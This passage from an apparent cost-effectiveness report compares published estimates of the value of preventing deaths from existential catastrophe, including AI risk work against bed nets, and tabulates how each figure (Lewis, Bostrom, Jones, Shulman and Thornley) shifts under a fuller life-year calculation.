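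Their programme looks much more cost-effective when everyone worldwide is counted. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 per life or $1,800 per life-year. With their preferred figure of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life and about $360 per life-year. The US government would consider either cost a bargain, but even $360 is about six times what bed nets cost per life-year.

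### The estimates side by side

The table shows each estimate's published value for a death and what changes with the full calculation. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, except for Shulman and Thornley's two totals and the starting figures from Lewis and Jones.

| Estimate | Original value per death | Value with the full calculation | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
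| Lewis | 32.5 years | 44.2 years | Mean cost per life-year falls from $9,200 to $6,800 |
| Bostrom | 40 years | 44.8 years | Risk threshold falls from 97.1% to 96.8% |
| AI work and bed nets, by remaining years | One life each | 44.8 years for AI work, 74.0 for bed nets | Advantage of AI work falls from 12 times to 7.3 |
| AI work and bed nets, by GiveWell's age values | One life each | 91 units for AI work, 127 for bed nets | Advantage of AI work falls from 12 times to 8.6 |
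| *The Black Hole Case* | $5 million | $5.8 million | Loss for the 2026 population rises from $42 to $48 quadrillion |
| Jones | $10 million | $11.5 million | Best spending rises from 15.8% to 17.7% of GDP |
| Shulman and Thornley | $7 million | $4.4 million, at $100,000 per year | Benefit to Americans falls from $646 to $412 billion |
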